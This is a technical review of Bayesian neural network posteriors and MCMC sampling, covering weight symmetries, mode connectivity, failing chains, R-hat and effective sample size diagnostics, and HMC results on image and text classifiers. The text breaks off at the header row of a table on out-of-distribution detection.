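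Adding hidden units connects the ridges without worsening the fit. *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (Kobialka, Kolb et al., 2026) analyses the linear network with $M$ hidden units, whose output depends on the weights only through the sum of the products $w_{1,m}w_{2,m}$. If that sum has to be 1, the best-fitting settings with the smallest weights are $w_1 = w_2 = v$, where $v$ is any vector of length 1 with $M$ entries. For $M=1$ there are two such vectors, $+1$ and $-1$, which are the two separate peaks. For $M=2$ they form a circle, around which the fit and the prior density stay constant. Half a turn flips every sign, and a quarter turn from $(1,0)$ to $(0,1)$ moves the whole product from the first unit to the second.

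ReLU networks with spare units behave similarly. Several units can together compute what one unit could, and changing their shares leaves both the function and the total squared weight unchanged. Kobialka and colleagues derived the distribution of these shares near the set of smallest-weight solutions. With $p$ inputs, it is a symmetric Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution for proportions that add up to 1, with parameter $(p+1)/2$.

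### Directions the data do not constrain

Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory describes models with ridges like these. In a regular statistical model, any move away from the best weights changes the predictions. The volume of weight settings whose average squared prediction error is below $\epsilon$ shrinks as $\epsilon^{d/2}$ for $d$ weights, and with enough data the posterior is close to a Gaussian. In a singular model, some moves leave the predictions unchanged, and the volume shrinks more slowly, as $\epsilon^{\lambda}$ up to logarithmic factors, where the learning coefficient $\lambda$ is at most $d/2$.

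Take the network $w_1w_2x$ as a small example, with a true function of zero and $x=1$, so that the squared error is $(w_1w_2)^2$. The error is zero on both axes, which cross at the origin, and $\lambda$ is $1/2$ instead of the 1 of a regular model with two weights. Within the square where both weights lie between $-1$ and 1, settings with an error below 0.0001 fill an area of about 0.22. For a regular model with error $w_1^2+w_2^2$, the area would be 0.0003, about 700 times smaller. A Gaussian cannot fit the cross shape, however much data there is. According to the theory, a model can still have many directions that do not affect its predictions and avoid overfitting. The expected excess loss of the Bayesian forecast is about $\lambda/n$ after $n$ observations, so these directions do not count as full parameters.

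Kobialka and colleagues used a simpler local approximation. Let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of the network's outputs on the training data with respect to its weights. Near a good setting, the inverse of the posterior covariance is approximately

$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2}J^\top J + \frac{1}{\tau^2}I.$$

In a direction that $J$ maps to zero, only the prior's term is left, so the posterior is exactly as wide as the prior. This fits the finding of Izmailov and colleagues that most weights in their classifiers kept nearly their prior width. Kobialka and colleagues found that redundant directions became more common as networks with one hidden layer grew, and that in the larger ones they appeared at nearly every sampled setting. However, the approximation holds only close to the chosen setting. A line tangent to the hyperbola $w_1w_2=1$ soon leaves the ridge, so a sampler has to follow the curve.

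The chain therefore has to travel the full width of the prior in the flat directions. If it falls short, the harm depends on whether the direction is flat at every input or only at the training inputs. Rescaling a ReLU unit leaves the network's output unchanged at every input, so exploring only part of that curve has no effect on the forecast. But $J$ covers only the training inputs, and a direction that is flat there can still change the function elsewhere. A chain that explores such a direction too little will make the function band too narrow away from the data, even though the fit to the training data looks perfect.

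### Copies and real alternatives

Wiese and colleagues proved that the copies do not matter for prediction. Divide weight space into regions $\mathcal{S}_1, \mathcal{S}_2, \dots$ so that each contains one representative of every function, and let $|\mathcal{E}|$ be the number of copies. If the number is finite and the prior gives copies equal density, then, apart from a negligible remainder,

$$p(y^*\mid x^*,\mathcal{D}) = |\mathcal{E}| \int_{\mathcal{S}_1} p(y^*\mid x^*,\theta)\,p(\theta\mid\mathcal{D})\,d\theta.$$

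A chain that explores one region thoroughly recovers the whole predictive distribution. The draws can also come from different regions, as long as together they represent the functions in the right proportions. In the network with $2.6\times10^{54}$ copies, the predictive distribution had settled after 1,274 draws, each from a separate chain.

Very small networks can also have modes that predict differently. In *Split personalities in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2022), Yallup, Handley and colleagues trained a classifier with two hidden units and nine parameters on noisy points from four clusters, with clusters at opposite corners in the same class. They used nested sampling, an algorithm that estimates how much probability each mode holds, and found 14 prominent modes. A prior that excludes equivalent copies reduced these to two, and the combined predictions did not appear to change.

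The two remaining modes drew different boundaries between the classes. One fitted the training data best but predicted new data worse than the weighted mixture of the two. The other predicted new data better than the mixture but fitted the training data worse. A chain stuck in either mode would have a sampling error that makes its predictions differ from the true posterior's, even if they happened to be better.

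Running many chains from different starting points makes it more likely that at least one reaches each mode. Wiese and colleagues worked through a case with three modes that a new chain reaches with probabilities of 0.57, 0.35 and 0.08. Under their general bound, 1,274 chains are enough to find all three with 99 per cent probability. That is far more than necessary, because the chance that $n$ chains all miss the rarest mode is $0.92^n$, which falls below 1 per cent at 56 chains.

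Even if the chains find every mode, the share of chains in each mode need not match its posterior probability, because chains that cannot move between modes end up in them according to where they started. Nested sampling estimates these probabilities, but Yallup and colleagues say it typically works only up to about 1,000 parameters.

### Does removing the copies help?

Copies of a solution do not change the exact forecast, so removing them could improve predictions only by making the posterior easier to sample or approximate. Wiese and colleagues removed them after sampling, which helped show how many distinct solutions there were. Their algorithm for tanh networks first undoes the sign flips and then sorts the units by clustering their weights. In a network with three hidden units, one mode remained on one data set and three on another, and the three gave visibly different fits.

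Other methods restrict the weights before sampling. One early proposal puts the biases in increasing order and fixes the length of each unit's weight vector. *Structured Partial Stochasticity in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2024) explains that critics objected that ordering achieves little when the biases are all near zero, and suggested adding fixed connections that skip a layer. The paper itself proposes fixing some of the weights. Fixing weights or adding connections changes which functions the prior favours, so a difference in predictions might not come from removing the equivalent solutions.

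Reports on whether removing symmetries helps are mixed. *Challenges in Markov chain Monte Carlo for Bayesian neural networks* (Papamarkou, Hinkle and colleagues, 2019) cites work in which constraints on the weights improved mixing. It also cites experiments with ordinary training in which removing symmetries lowered the accuracy of small image networks and made no difference to large ones.

The gain could be larger for methods that approximate the posterior with a single Gaussian, which cannot represent several copies at once. *A Compact Representation for Bayesian Neural Networks By Removing Permutation Symmetry* (2024) pursues this idea with a 512-unit network for handwritten digits. It relies on the conjecture that only one mode remains once the equivalent orderings of units are removed. The small networks of Wiese and of Yallup are counterexamples, at least at their size. Wider networks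 may well come closer to satisfying the conjecture, since spare units connect solutions that would otherwise be separate.

### Low-loss paths, and why a chain may not use them

Large networks seem to have connected solutions. In 2018, Garipov et al. and Draxler et al. found curved paths between separately trained networks along which the training loss stays low, a property known as mode connectivity. This loss, which ordinary training minimises, matches the potential energy $U$ up to scale when it includes a suitable penalty on the weights. Straight low-loss paths are harder to find, and *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) notes that researchers now usually reorder the units of one network to match the other before they test a straight line.

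A low-loss path has no density barrier along it, but how often a chain follows the path also depends on the volume around it, meaning the posterior's width in all the other directions. If 1,000 directions are each 1 per cent narrower in the middle of the path than at its ends, the middle holds about 23,000 times less probability per unit of length, even though the density along the path never drops.

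Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab (2025), in *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, found this kind of narrowing between image classifiers. They built each path as a string of intermediate networks joined by artificial springs, lowered the loss of every network on the string, and added new ones wherever the loss was still too high. The loss along the path was often lower than at its ends, but the curvature rose sharply towards the middle, which means the valley narrowed there. They then started ordinary noisy training from a network partway along the path and constrained it to the path. The network drifted back to the nearer end, even where that raised its loss, and it drifted faster with smaller batches and larger learning rates, which both add noise. Without the constraint, the network left the path.

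Di Carlo and colleagues studied training, whose noise differs from the randomness of an MCMC sampler. But the effect of volume is a property of the posterior itself, so even a correct sampler would rarely visit a narrow middle section. Nobody has measured the size of this effect for a sampled posterior along these paths.

One response is to build a wider route for the chain. In *Paths and Ambient Spaces in Neural Loss Landscapes*, Dold, Kobialka and colleagues (2025) train a whole curve of networks at once by repeatedly picking a random point on the curve and adjusting the curve's control points to lower the loss there. They then sample in a low-dimensional tunnel around the curve. The sampler can move between quite different networks, but it explores only the part of the posterior inside the tunnel.

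### How often chains fail in practice

Sommer and colleagues tested how often chains work without any help. They ran HMC and NUTS on regression problems with 308 to 45,730 observations, using networks with up to seven layers and up to 64 units per layer. Each setting had up to 12 chains, normally with 10,000 warm-up steps and 8,000 recorded draws. The minimum standard was that a chain's predictions had a lower error than a linear model's. The table gives the share of NUTS chains that met this minimum on two of the data sets, with a standard Gaussian prior.

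| Hidden layers | Aerofoil noise, ReLU | Aerofoil noise, tanh | Concrete strength, ReLU | Concrete strength, tanh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, 2 units | 97% | 100% | 89% | 100% |
| One, 8 units | 89% | 100% | 69% | 100% |
| One, 64 units | 36% | 64% | 8% | 56% |
| Three, 32 units each | 0% | 67% | 0% | 38% |

The largest of these networks has fewer than 2,500 weights. Neither changing the prior's scale by a factor of 100 nor replacing the Gaussian with a Laplace distribution had much effect on the shares. Extending the warm-up to as many as 100,000 steps almost never improved performance.

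HMC with fixed settings did far worse, beating the linear model in only 1 per cent of experiments. But in the direct comparison, the researchers took HMC's step size and trajectory rule from the image-classifier study of Izmailov and colleagues and allowed only ten warm-up iterations. The result shows how badly borrowed settings can work on a new problem, and is little evidence about well-tuned HMC.

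With two layers of 16 tanh units, at least 10 of the 12 chains beat the linear model on each data set. On all six data sets, averaging the chains that worked gave a lower test error than a deep ensemble of 12 networks trained separately from different random starts. The average also had a lower error than a tuned random forest on four of them. The predictive bands were overconfident at first, but their coverage came close to the stated level as the researchers added chains and draws. Adding chains raised the log predictive density more clearly than it reduced the error of the average prediction, which suggests that the chains had found different functions.

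In a network with six hidden layers, the chains stayed in separate modes for the weights of the first and output layers but moved widely in the middle layers. Sommer and colleagues suggest that the first and last layers have less freedom because they connect directly to the data. If so, the number of chains needed depends on the few separate modes in those layers, not on the total number of copies.

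### Why chains die

The failed chains followed a pattern that Sommer and colleagues call a dying sampler. During warm-up, NUTS tries large steps and rejects nearly all of them, so the automatic tuning shrinks the step size. The sampler accepts the tiny steps, so the acceptance rate looks healthy, but the chain stays near its starting point for the rest of the run. In one ReLU network with three layers of ten units, most chains were stuck in this way within 100 warm-up steps.

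Inactive units may cause some chains to die, but they cannot be the main cause. A ReLU unit whose input is negative for every training example outputs zero, so the likelihood gives no gradient for its weights. Kobialka and colleagues calculate that in a simple network with $M$ units and a positive input, all the units start inactive with probability $2^{-M}$. This becomes rarer as the network gets wider, while dying chains become more common. Sommer and colleagues also found that leaky ReLU, whose gradient is never exactly zero, helped very little. A truncated ReLU, whose output has an upper limit, avoided the problem.

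ReLU chains probably fail more often than tanh chains because ReLU units have no upper limit on their output. Suppose a chain starts at weights drawn from a standard Gaussian. Each ReLU layer of 32 units then multiplies the variance of the signal by about 16, half the number of units, and so its standard deviation by 4. After three layers the output is about 64 times as large as the signal that entered the first layer's units, while the data have a standard deviation of 1. The errors are then so large and the gradients so steep that only tiny steps are stable. More units make the factor larger, and more layers apply it more often. Tanh outputs stay between -1 and 1, so the standard deviation of the final output stays below about 6 at any depth. This is still a poor start, which fits the table, where tanh chains fail less often but fail more in large networks than in small ones.

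So chains are harder to start in networks with more units, although the solutions of these networks are better connected. A warm start, which begins each chain at weights found by ordinary training, largely solves the starting problem. Kobialka and colleagues studied how well the solutions are connected, using up to 10,000 chains per network. In large networks, the distribution of a single weight or a pair of weights, pooled over all chains, was smooth and without gaps. For a fully connected network and a convolutional one, the log predictive density stopped improving after about 10 to 20 chains.

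They take the smoothness as a sign that the posterior is one connected surface. This is weak evidence, because a huge number of separate copies would look just as smooth when projected onto one or two axes. They also say that a single chain is unlikely to move between different ways of dividing the computation among units. The levelling-off is better evidence because it concerns the predictions directly, but it only shows that further chains started in the same way add little. A mode that none of the starting points leads to would not affect it.

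## How can one tell whether the chains have converged?

A chain that fails early is easy to spot because its predictions are worse than a linear model's. Other sampling errors are harder to find because the exact posterior is not available to compare with the draws. Practitioners therefore run several chains from different starting points, then use R-hat to check whether the chains agree and effective sample size to check how much information the draws contain.

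### R-hat

Both diagnostics apply to one number at a time, such as a single weight or the function's value at one input. Suppose $K$ chains each record $S$ draws of that number. Let $W$ be the average variance within a chain and $D$ the variance of the $K$ chain means. If every chain has explored the whole posterior, $W$ estimates the posterior variance, and the chain means differ only by chance, so $D$ is close to zero. If the chains have stayed in different regions, each has seen only part of the spread, so $W$ is too small and $D$ is large. Gelman and Rubin proposed R-hat in 1992. It compares a variance estimate that includes the disagreement between chains with one that leaves it out:

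$$\hat R = \sqrt{\frac{\frac{S-1}{S}\,W + D}{W}} \;\approx\; \sqrt{1+\frac{D}{W}}.$$

For example, two chains have means 0 and 1 and a within-chain variance of 1. The overall mean is 0.5, so $D = (0.25+0.25)/(2-1) = 0.5$ and R-hat is $\sqrt{1.5}\approx 1.22$. Including the disagreement between the chains therefore increases the estimated standard deviation by 22 per cent. Published versions of R-hat differ slightly. *Sampling the Funnel* adds $D/K$ to the pooled variance, which would raise R-hat in this example to 1.32.

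For a long time, the usual rule was to stop sampling once R-hat fell below 1.1. Vehtari and colleagues recommended a threshold of 1.01 in 2021. With two chains, the means can differ by up to 0.65 standard deviations under the old limit, but only 0.2 under the new one.

R-hat in this form can miss a chain that is still drifting. Suppose one chain spends its first half around $-1$ and its second half around $+1$, while another does the reverse. Both have mean 0, so R-hat is 1. Split R-hat cuts each chain in half and treats the halves as separate chains. If the variance within each half is 1, the four means give $D = 4/3$ and a split R-hat of 1.53. *To MCMC or not to MCMC* (2025), a comparison of methods for penalised regression, plots a case where classical R-hat is 1 and split R-hat is 1.56.

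The formula also compares only means, so two chains with the same mean but standard deviations of 1 and 3 would get an R-hat of 1. This matters for uncertainty bands because their width depends on the spread. One remedy, called folding, is to replace each draw with its distance from the median of all draws and recompute R-hat. Current software usually also replaces the draws with scores based on their ranks, so that a few extreme values cannot dominate the variances.

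### Effective sample size

Even when all chains explore the same distribution, successive draws resemble one another. If $\rho_t$ is the correlation between draws $t$ steps apart and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of a single draw, the average of $S$ draws has variance

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar\psi) \;\approx\; \frac{\sigma^2}{S}\Big(1+2\sum_{t\ge 1}\rho_t\Big).$$

The average of $n$ independent draws would have variance $\sigma^2/n$. Setting the two equal and solving for $n$ gives the effective sample size:

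$$\mathrm{ESS} = \frac{S}{1+2\sum_{t\ge1}\rho_t}.$$

For several chains, the numerator of the effective sample size is the total number of draws. If the correlation at lag $t$ is $0.9^t$, the sum over positive lags is 9, and 10,000 draws are equivalent to about 526 independent ones. If the correlation is $0.99^t$, they are equivalent to about 50.

Estimating the ends of a band takes more draws than estimating its centre. With 100 independent draws, the probability below the estimated lower end of a 95% band is 2.5 per cent, give or take about 1.6 percentage points. With 1,000 draws, the error is about 0.5 points. Many programs therefore report a separate effective sample size for the tails.

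The two diagnostics are related. If all chains sample the same distribution, the variance of their means is about $W$ divided by the effective sample size of one chain, so

$$\hat R \approx \sqrt{1+\frac{1}{\mathrm{ESS\ per\ chain}}}.$$

An R-hat of 1.1 then corresponds to about 5 independent draws per chain, and 1.01 to about 50. Even 50 draws per chain are few for estimating the ends of an uncertainty band, so it makes sense to check the effective sample size as well as R-hat.

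### Different weights, same function

R-hat is based on the assumption that every chain should sample the same distribution of the monitored quantity. The individual weights of a neural network do have a single posterior distribution, but it is spread over so many weight settings that produce the same functions that no chain will cover it.

Suppose a network has a single tanh unit and its function is $v\tanh(ux)$. One chain samples $u$ around $+2$ and the other around $-2$, both with variance 1, and the sign of $v$ is flipped as well. The overall mean of $u$ is 0, so the variance of the chain means is $D = (4+4)/(2-1) = 8$. The R-hat of $u$ is therefore $\sqrt{9} = 3$, which would normally indicate a serious convergence failure. But flipping the signs of both $u$ and $v$ leaves the function unchanged, so the function values at any input $x$ have the same distribution in both chains, and their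 R-hat is close to 1.

A large R-hat for a weight therefore doesn't show whether the forecast is wrong, which is a reason to monitor quantities that stay the same when hidden units swap places or change sign. *Improved Analysis for Hessian-free High-resolution Monte Carlo Sampling* (2026), a study of gradient-based samplers, does this for a network with 13 weights and biases by comparing the distributions of its predicted probabilities instead of distances between weight settings.

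### A region no chain visits

The opposite error is more dangerous, because the diagnostics look good even though the chains have missed part of the posterior. The posterior from the first section puts half its probability on functions near $m$ and half on functions near $m+0.1$, each group with a standard deviation of 0.03. If four chains all start in the lower group and stay there, R-hat is 1 for both the function and the weights, and the effective sample size may be in the thousands. The band is still too narrow, because it leaves out the upper group.

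If one of the four chains had started in the upper group, the function's R-hat would have been 1.94, a clear sign that the chains had not converged. Whether R-hat detects the problem therefore depends on where the chains start. If each start has a one in ten chance of leading to the upper group, all four chains miss it with probability 0.66. Starting the chains from trained networks does not remove this risk, since the chains may all miss a group of functions that ordinary training rarely finds.

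No diagnostic computed from the draws alone can rule this out. A Metropolis chain only uses ratios of posterior density between its current point and the points it proposes. If no proposal lands in the second region, adding that region to the posterior or deleting it would not change the draws. *Convergence of Independence Metropolis-Hastings Algorithms in High Dimensions* (2026) studies the problem for a simpler sampler, whose proposals ignore the chain's current position, and shows that an inaccurate run can pass a diagnostic such as R-hat with non-negligible probability.

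Simulation-based calibration avoids this problem by using artificial data for which the true function is known. The tester draws weights from the prior, simulates a data set from that network, runs the sampler on it and records where the true function value ranks among the sampled values. If the sampler is exact, every rank is equally likely over many repetitions. If the chains regularly miss half of the posterior, the true value often lies outside the sampled range, and the ranks cluster at the ends. *Sampling the Funnel* notes that the procedure can detect bias even when the ordinary diagnostics look fine. But each repetition requires its own sampling run, so a hundred repetitions are practical only for small networks. Data simulated from the prior may also lead to a posterior that is easier or harder to sample than the one for the real data.

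### Ten chains on four small problems

Papamarkou and colleagues computed both diagnostics for networks small enough for very long runs. The networks learned a noisy version of XOR, in which points in opposite corners of a square belong to the same class, predicted diabetes from medical measurements, and identified the species of penguins and hawks. They had one or two hidden layers of two sigmoid units and between 9 and 29 weights and biases. For each problem and sampler, the researchers ran ten chains of 110,000 iterations and discarded the first 10,000. They used versions of R-hat and effective sample size that combine all the weights into one number. Accuracy was calculated for each chain separately, using its last 10,000 draws, and then averaged over the ten chains.

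| Problem | Sampler | R-hat of the weights | ESS per chain | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy XOR | Random walk | 1.21 | 540 | 75.9% |
| Noisy XOR | HMC | 13.87 | 25,448 | 74.8% |
| Noisy XOR | Chains that swap states | 2.29 | 4,083 | 87.6% |
| Diabetes | Random walk | 1.0007 | 93 | 79.3% |
| Diabetes | HMC | 1.0001 | 718 | 80.4% |
| Penguins | Random walk | 1.02 | 217 | 100% |
| Penguins | HMC | 1.61 | 3,127 | 100% |
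| Hawks | Random walk | 1.03 | 168 | 98.0% |
| Hawks | HMC | 1.44 | 1,838 | 98.0% |

Only the diabetes runs met the R-hat limit of 1.01, and they had the lowest effective sample sizes. HMC on XOR had the highest effective sample size and the worst R-hat. This is possible because the effective sample size describes each chain separately, so a chain that moves quickly around one region gets a high value even if its samples differ from those of all the other chains.

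Plots of individual weights showed some of the reasons. In the XOR network, two random-walk chains settled near $+8$ and $-8$ for the same outgoing weight and stayed there for the whole run. On the penguin data, two chains moved to what looked like the mirror-image region about halfway through. These are sign-flipped copies. (Sigmoid units have them too, if the bias of the next layer shifts to compensate.)

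Copies probably explain much of the disagreement on penguins and hawks, where the predictions were excellent anyway. Copies cannot explain all of it on XOR, where two of the HMC chains each recovered about half of the true labels across the square and gave highly uncertain predictions for the other half. The two chains had sampled different functions, so the sampling error affected the predictions.

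The third XOR sampler did better. It normally runs chains at different temperatures and lets them swap states, because chains can cross flattened versions of the posterior more easily. After pilot runs, the researchers set all ten temperatures to 1, so every chain had the same target. The swaps then let one recorded chain collect draws from wherever the ten had settled. The sampler's advantage probably came from combining several regions, which pooling separate chains can also do.

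### What accurate predictions show

Papamarkou and colleagues conclude that an exact sample of the weights is rather implausible, but that accurate prediction is a realistic goal. Their results support the claim about accuracy, because the unconverged chains had clearly learned from the data. They predicted better than weights drawn from the prior, which were right 48 per cent of the time on XOR, 36 per cent on penguins and 29 per cent on hawks.

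Accuracy is much less informative about uncertainty. It depends only on which class gets the highest probability, so a network scores 100 per cent whether it gives every penguin's true species a probability of 0.51 or 0.999. Ordinary training can also reach high accuracy, even though it produces a single weight setting and therefore a function band of zero width.

The paper also reports that an unconverged chain gave the correct class a probability of 0.53 for an XOR point near the boundary between classes and 0.98 for a point further away. On the hawk data, the probability of the correct species was 0.53 for a bird whose measurements fell among those of another species and 0.996 for a typical member of its own species. This ordering is sensible, but it does not show that 0.53 is the right number or how much the sampled networks disagree about it. Checking that would require a reference posterior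 for the function values, or at least calibration tests on held-out data.

### Checking chains one at a time, layer by layer

Sommer and colleagues found that averaging R-hat over all the weights of a deep network can also give an acceptable value when the first layer's chains are far apart. R-hat divides by the within-chain variance $W$, which is much larger in the middle layers, where the chains move widely, than in the first and last. If the chain means have a variance of 4, R-hat is 2.24 in a layer with $W=1$ but only 1.08 in a layer with $W=25$. They recommend reporting R-hat separately for each layer.

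They also recommend applying R-hat within a single chain. Their measure, $\widehat{cR}$, cuts a chain into several consecutive pieces, usually four, and treats them as separate chains. A high value means that the chain is still drifting or moves too slowly. Copies found by other chains do not affect the value, since it is computed from one chain. Chains from networks that predicted well and were well calibrated had values around 1.1 or below. Given how R-hat relates to effective sample size, 1.1 corresponds to about 5 independent draws per piece, or 20 per chain. That is very few for estimating the ends of a band from one chain, although pooling chains helps.

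Their other tool recomputes the log predictive density on held-out data after each draw, using the average forecast of all the draws in the chain so far. When this score levels off, more draws from that chain no longer improve the forecast. Practitioners can use this to stop an unpromising chain early and start another. The score also levels off when a chain is stuck in one region, so it helps to compare the levels that different chains reach.

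Sommer and colleagues found low effective sample sizes for the weights, with no clear pattern across layers, and suspect that the measure is unsuitable for networks with many redundant weights. The effective sample size of a function value does not have this problem, because it isn't reduced when a chain moves slowly along a direction in weight space that never changes the function.

### Checking the functions

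One common check is to compute R-hat separately for the prediction at each test input, as Izmailov and colleagues did in their large HMC study. Fortuin and colleagues instead computed it for a single score over the whole test set, such as the log-likelihood of each sampled network. Sommer and colleagues tried several versions on networks that predicted well. R-hat was close to 1.1 for the prediction error but often considerably higher for the log-likelihood, because the chains differed in how well they captured uncertainty.

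They argue that such a measure is unsuitable because it penalises chains for visiting different modes, which good sampling requires. This is only partly right. Two chains that had each explored the whole posterior would agree on the distribution of every function value, so a persistently large function R-hat always means that at least one chain has missed part of the posterior. It does not show that the pooled forecast is bad, however. Their own chains disagreed about the functions, and the predictive bands still came close to the stated coverage.

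R-hat also depends on which quantity goes into the formula. In the pointwise check as Sommer and colleagues describe it, each sampled network generates a simulated observation, which includes noise. Take two chains with function values around $m$ and $m+0.1$, each with a standard deviation of 0.03, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. For the function values, $D=0.005$ and $W=0.0009$, so R-hat is 2.56. For the simulated observations, $W$ is 0.0409 and R-hat is only 1.06, which is below the old limit. Because the noise hides the disagreement between the chains, a check of a function band should use $f_\theta(x)$ itself.

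Whether the chains appear to have converged also depends on the inputs used to compare them. Some directions in weight space change the function only away from the training data, so chains can agree on test inputs that resemble those data and disagree on inputs further away.

### Grouping the chains

A large R-hat computed over four chains can mean either that they have found two modes or that none of them has settled. Gu, Lakatos and Hamis (2026), in *The MCMC convergence graph*, compute R-hat for every pair of chains and link two chains if their R-hat is below a threshold, by default 1.05. Linked chains form groups. If one group contains every chain, the chains generally agree. Several groups suggest several modes, and a chain without links has either found a mode alone or failed to mix.

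In one of their examples, eight chains sampled a target with two equally probable modes. The ordinary R-hat was 5.7, and the graph split the chains into groups of five and three, with pairwise R-hat values very close to 1 within each group. In another, a model of a drug's movement through the body had R-hat values between 8 and 18 for four of its exchange rates. The two groups of chains had swapped the labels of two body compartments, which left the predicted concentrations unchanged, just as swapping two hidden units leaves a neural network's predictions unchanged.

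Each mode needs at least two chains to form a group. If there are $M$ equally likely modes and $n$ chains, the expected number of chains that are alone in their mode is

$$n\left(1-\frac1M\right)^{n-1}.$$

With three equally likely modes, an average of 0.8 chains out of 6 would be alone in their mode, and 0.14 out of 12. None of the paper's examples is a neural network. In a network, each solution has so many copies that, by the same formula, practically every chain would be alone. The method could still work on function values at a set of inputs, where copies of a solution would be grouped together and different solutions would not.

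The graph cannot find modes that no chain has visited, and the size of a group does not show how probable its mode is. The groups of five and three in the first example came from equally probable modes. Gu and colleagues suggest combining the graph with stacking, which weights each group by how well it predicts data. That can improve the forecasts, but the result no longer estimates the posterior.

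### When the outputs converge and the weights do not

Arnstad, Rønneberg and Storvik (2026), in *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks*, propose priors that push most of a network's weights towards zero and let a few stay large. They tested these priors on networks with one layer of 16 tanh units and simulated data with ten inputs, only five of which mattered. For the diagnostics, they ran NUTS with 5,000 warm-up steps and 2,000 recorded draws per chain.

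The R-hat of the network's output was at most 1.021 for every prior and data set size. The weight-space results were much less reassuring. With 100 training points and one of the new priors, there were 0.59 divergences per draw, compared with 0.004 for a Gaussian prior. Divergences are a sign that the steps are too large. The median effective sample size of the parameters was 24 per cent of the number of draws, compared with 90 per cent for the Gaussian.

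Arnstad and colleagues attribute the weaker weight diagnostics partly to copies and partly to the curved shape of the posterior. Copies alone do not cause divergences, though. A sampler that keeps diverging may be missing a narrow region, and the chains can agree on their outputs because they all miss it. The researchers got better evidence by changing the sampler. Smaller steps, longer trajectories and looser constraints generally improved the weight diagnostics and made no appreciable difference to the predictions or the posterior summaries of the output. If the chains had been missing an important region, smaller steps should have given them a better chance to enter it and shift the outputs. This test needs little enough compute to run routinely on small networks, and it is more informative than re-examining the same draws.

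### How much to trust either kind of diagnostic

Sommer and Rügamer argue that weight diagnostics are uninformative for Bayesian neural networks and that function diagnostics can encourage "misleading homogeneity". The second point follows because R-hat measures agreement between chains. Four chains started from one trained network will probably agree better than four started from separately trained networks, even if the second set covers more of the posterior and gives a better-calibrated uncertainty band. In that case, picking the setup with the lower R-hat would give the worse sample.

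Their conclusion about weights holds for comparing raw weights between chains, where large $\widehat{R}$ values are normal. It is too broad if it includes measures within a single chain, such as the layer-wise $\widehat{cR}$ that Sommer helped to develop, because those still reveal drift. Divergences are also informative.

They think nobody can guarantee convergence for a large network with a realistic amount of computation, so sampling is also an approximate method and should be compared with other approximations on the quality of its forecasts and uncertainty estimates. They call better diagnostics for these networks an open problem. They also recommend storing most or all draws instead of thinning them, partly so that researchers can examine how each chain moved.

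## What did full-data sampling find on image and text classifiers?

In 2021, Izmailov and colleagues ran HMC on image and text classifiers, using the whole training set for every gradient. Earlier studies of such networks had mostly used samplers that needed less computation, so it was hard to tell whether the sampler or the posterior caused a poor prediction. Long HMC runs can distinguish these causes if the samples represent the posterior, but some critics doubt that they do.

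### Networks, data and baselines

The researchers used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain small colour photographs in 10 and 100 classes, and IMDB, which contains film reviews labelled positive or negative. They classified the images with ResNet-20, a 20-layer network with roughly 270,000 weights, and the reviews with a CNN-LSTM, which combines convolutional and recurrent layers. They ran three chains on each data set, which gave 720 sampled networks for each image set and 1,200 for the reviews.

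They changed the usual ResNet recipe in three ways. Batch normalisation makes the output for one image depend on the other images in its batch, so the likelihood no longer has one factor per image. They replaced it with filter response normalisation, which treats each image separately. They also replaced ReLU, which has a kink at zero, with the smooth Swish function. According to *Parameter Expanded Stochastic Gradient Markov Chain Monte Carlo* (2025), a study of small-batch samplers on the same network, Swish gives a smoother posterior surface. Finally, they left out data augmentation, the common practice of training on randomly flipped and cropped copies of the images, because it is unclear how many observations those copies should count as in the likelihood.

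All methods used the same training data. The baselines were a single network trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), a deep ensemble of 50 networks, stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), and mean-field variational inference. SGLD is a sampler that takes noisy small-batch steps and skips the acceptance test. One SGLD chain made 10,000 passes through the data and yielded 900 networks. Mean-field variational inference fits an independent Gaussian to each weight. The fit started from a trained network, and predictions averaged 50 draws from the fitted Gaussians.

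### Accuracy, likelihood and calibration

HMC had the highest accuracy and the highest log-likelihood on all three data sets. On CIFAR-10 the accuracies were as follows.

| Method | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| HMC | 89.64% |
| SGLD | 89.32% |
| Deep ensemble of 50 networks | 88.49% |
| Mean-field variational inference | 86.45% |
| One network trained by SGD | 83.44% |

HMC was much more accurate than a single SGD network. Most of the gain came from averaging, since a typical HMC sample was less accurate than the SGD network. HMC and SGLD differed by only about 32 images out of 10,000, roughly one standard error of either accuracy, although SGLD made about 6,000 times fewer passes through the data. Their averaged predictions still differed, so similar accuracy does not mean that SGLD found the same posterior.

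The network can reach higher accuracies than these. The single network was trained without data augmentation, which normally helps ordinary training a great deal. *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?* (Marek, Paige and Izmailov, 2024) reports almost 94 per cent accuracy for a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, using augmentation and a prior that favours confident predictions. The table is a fair comparison under conditions that suit HMC, but it doesn't show how HMC would compare with the best ordinary training.

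HMC had no such lead in calibration. On the image data, the single network had the worst expected calibration error (ECE), while the other methods were close to one another. Variational inference was particularly well calibrated on CIFAR-100, even though HMC predicted more accurately. HMC's ECE was also only competitive on the reviews. A method that makes more mistakes can match HMC's ECE if its predictions are suitably less confident.

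On IMDB, a slightly sharpened posterior had a lower ECE than the standard one, which suggests that HMC's probabilities there were slightly underconfident, whereas the usual concern with neural networks is overconfidence.

The researchers found a similar pattern on five small regression problems, using a network with 50 hidden units that predicted both a mean and a noise level. HMC typically had lower error and higher log-likelihood. On the Boston housing data, two of the methods that need less compute had slightly lower average error but much worse log-likelihood, which means their predictive distributions were poor even though their average predictions were good.

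All these scores evaluate the averaged forecast rather than the spread of the sampled functions. The results are good evidence that sampled networks can predict well and give sensible probabilities on data similar to their training data, but weaker evidence about how much the sampled functions should disagree.

### Unfamiliar images

A network with good uncertainty estimates should be less confident about images unlike those it trained on. To test this, the researchers showed the CIFAR-10 classifiers images from CIFAR-100, which contains other kinds of objects, and from SVHN, which contains photographed house numbers. They measured the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which here is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar image gets a lower confidence than a randomly chosen familiar one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation.

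| Unfamiliar images | HMC | Deep ensemble | ODIN | Mahalanobis |
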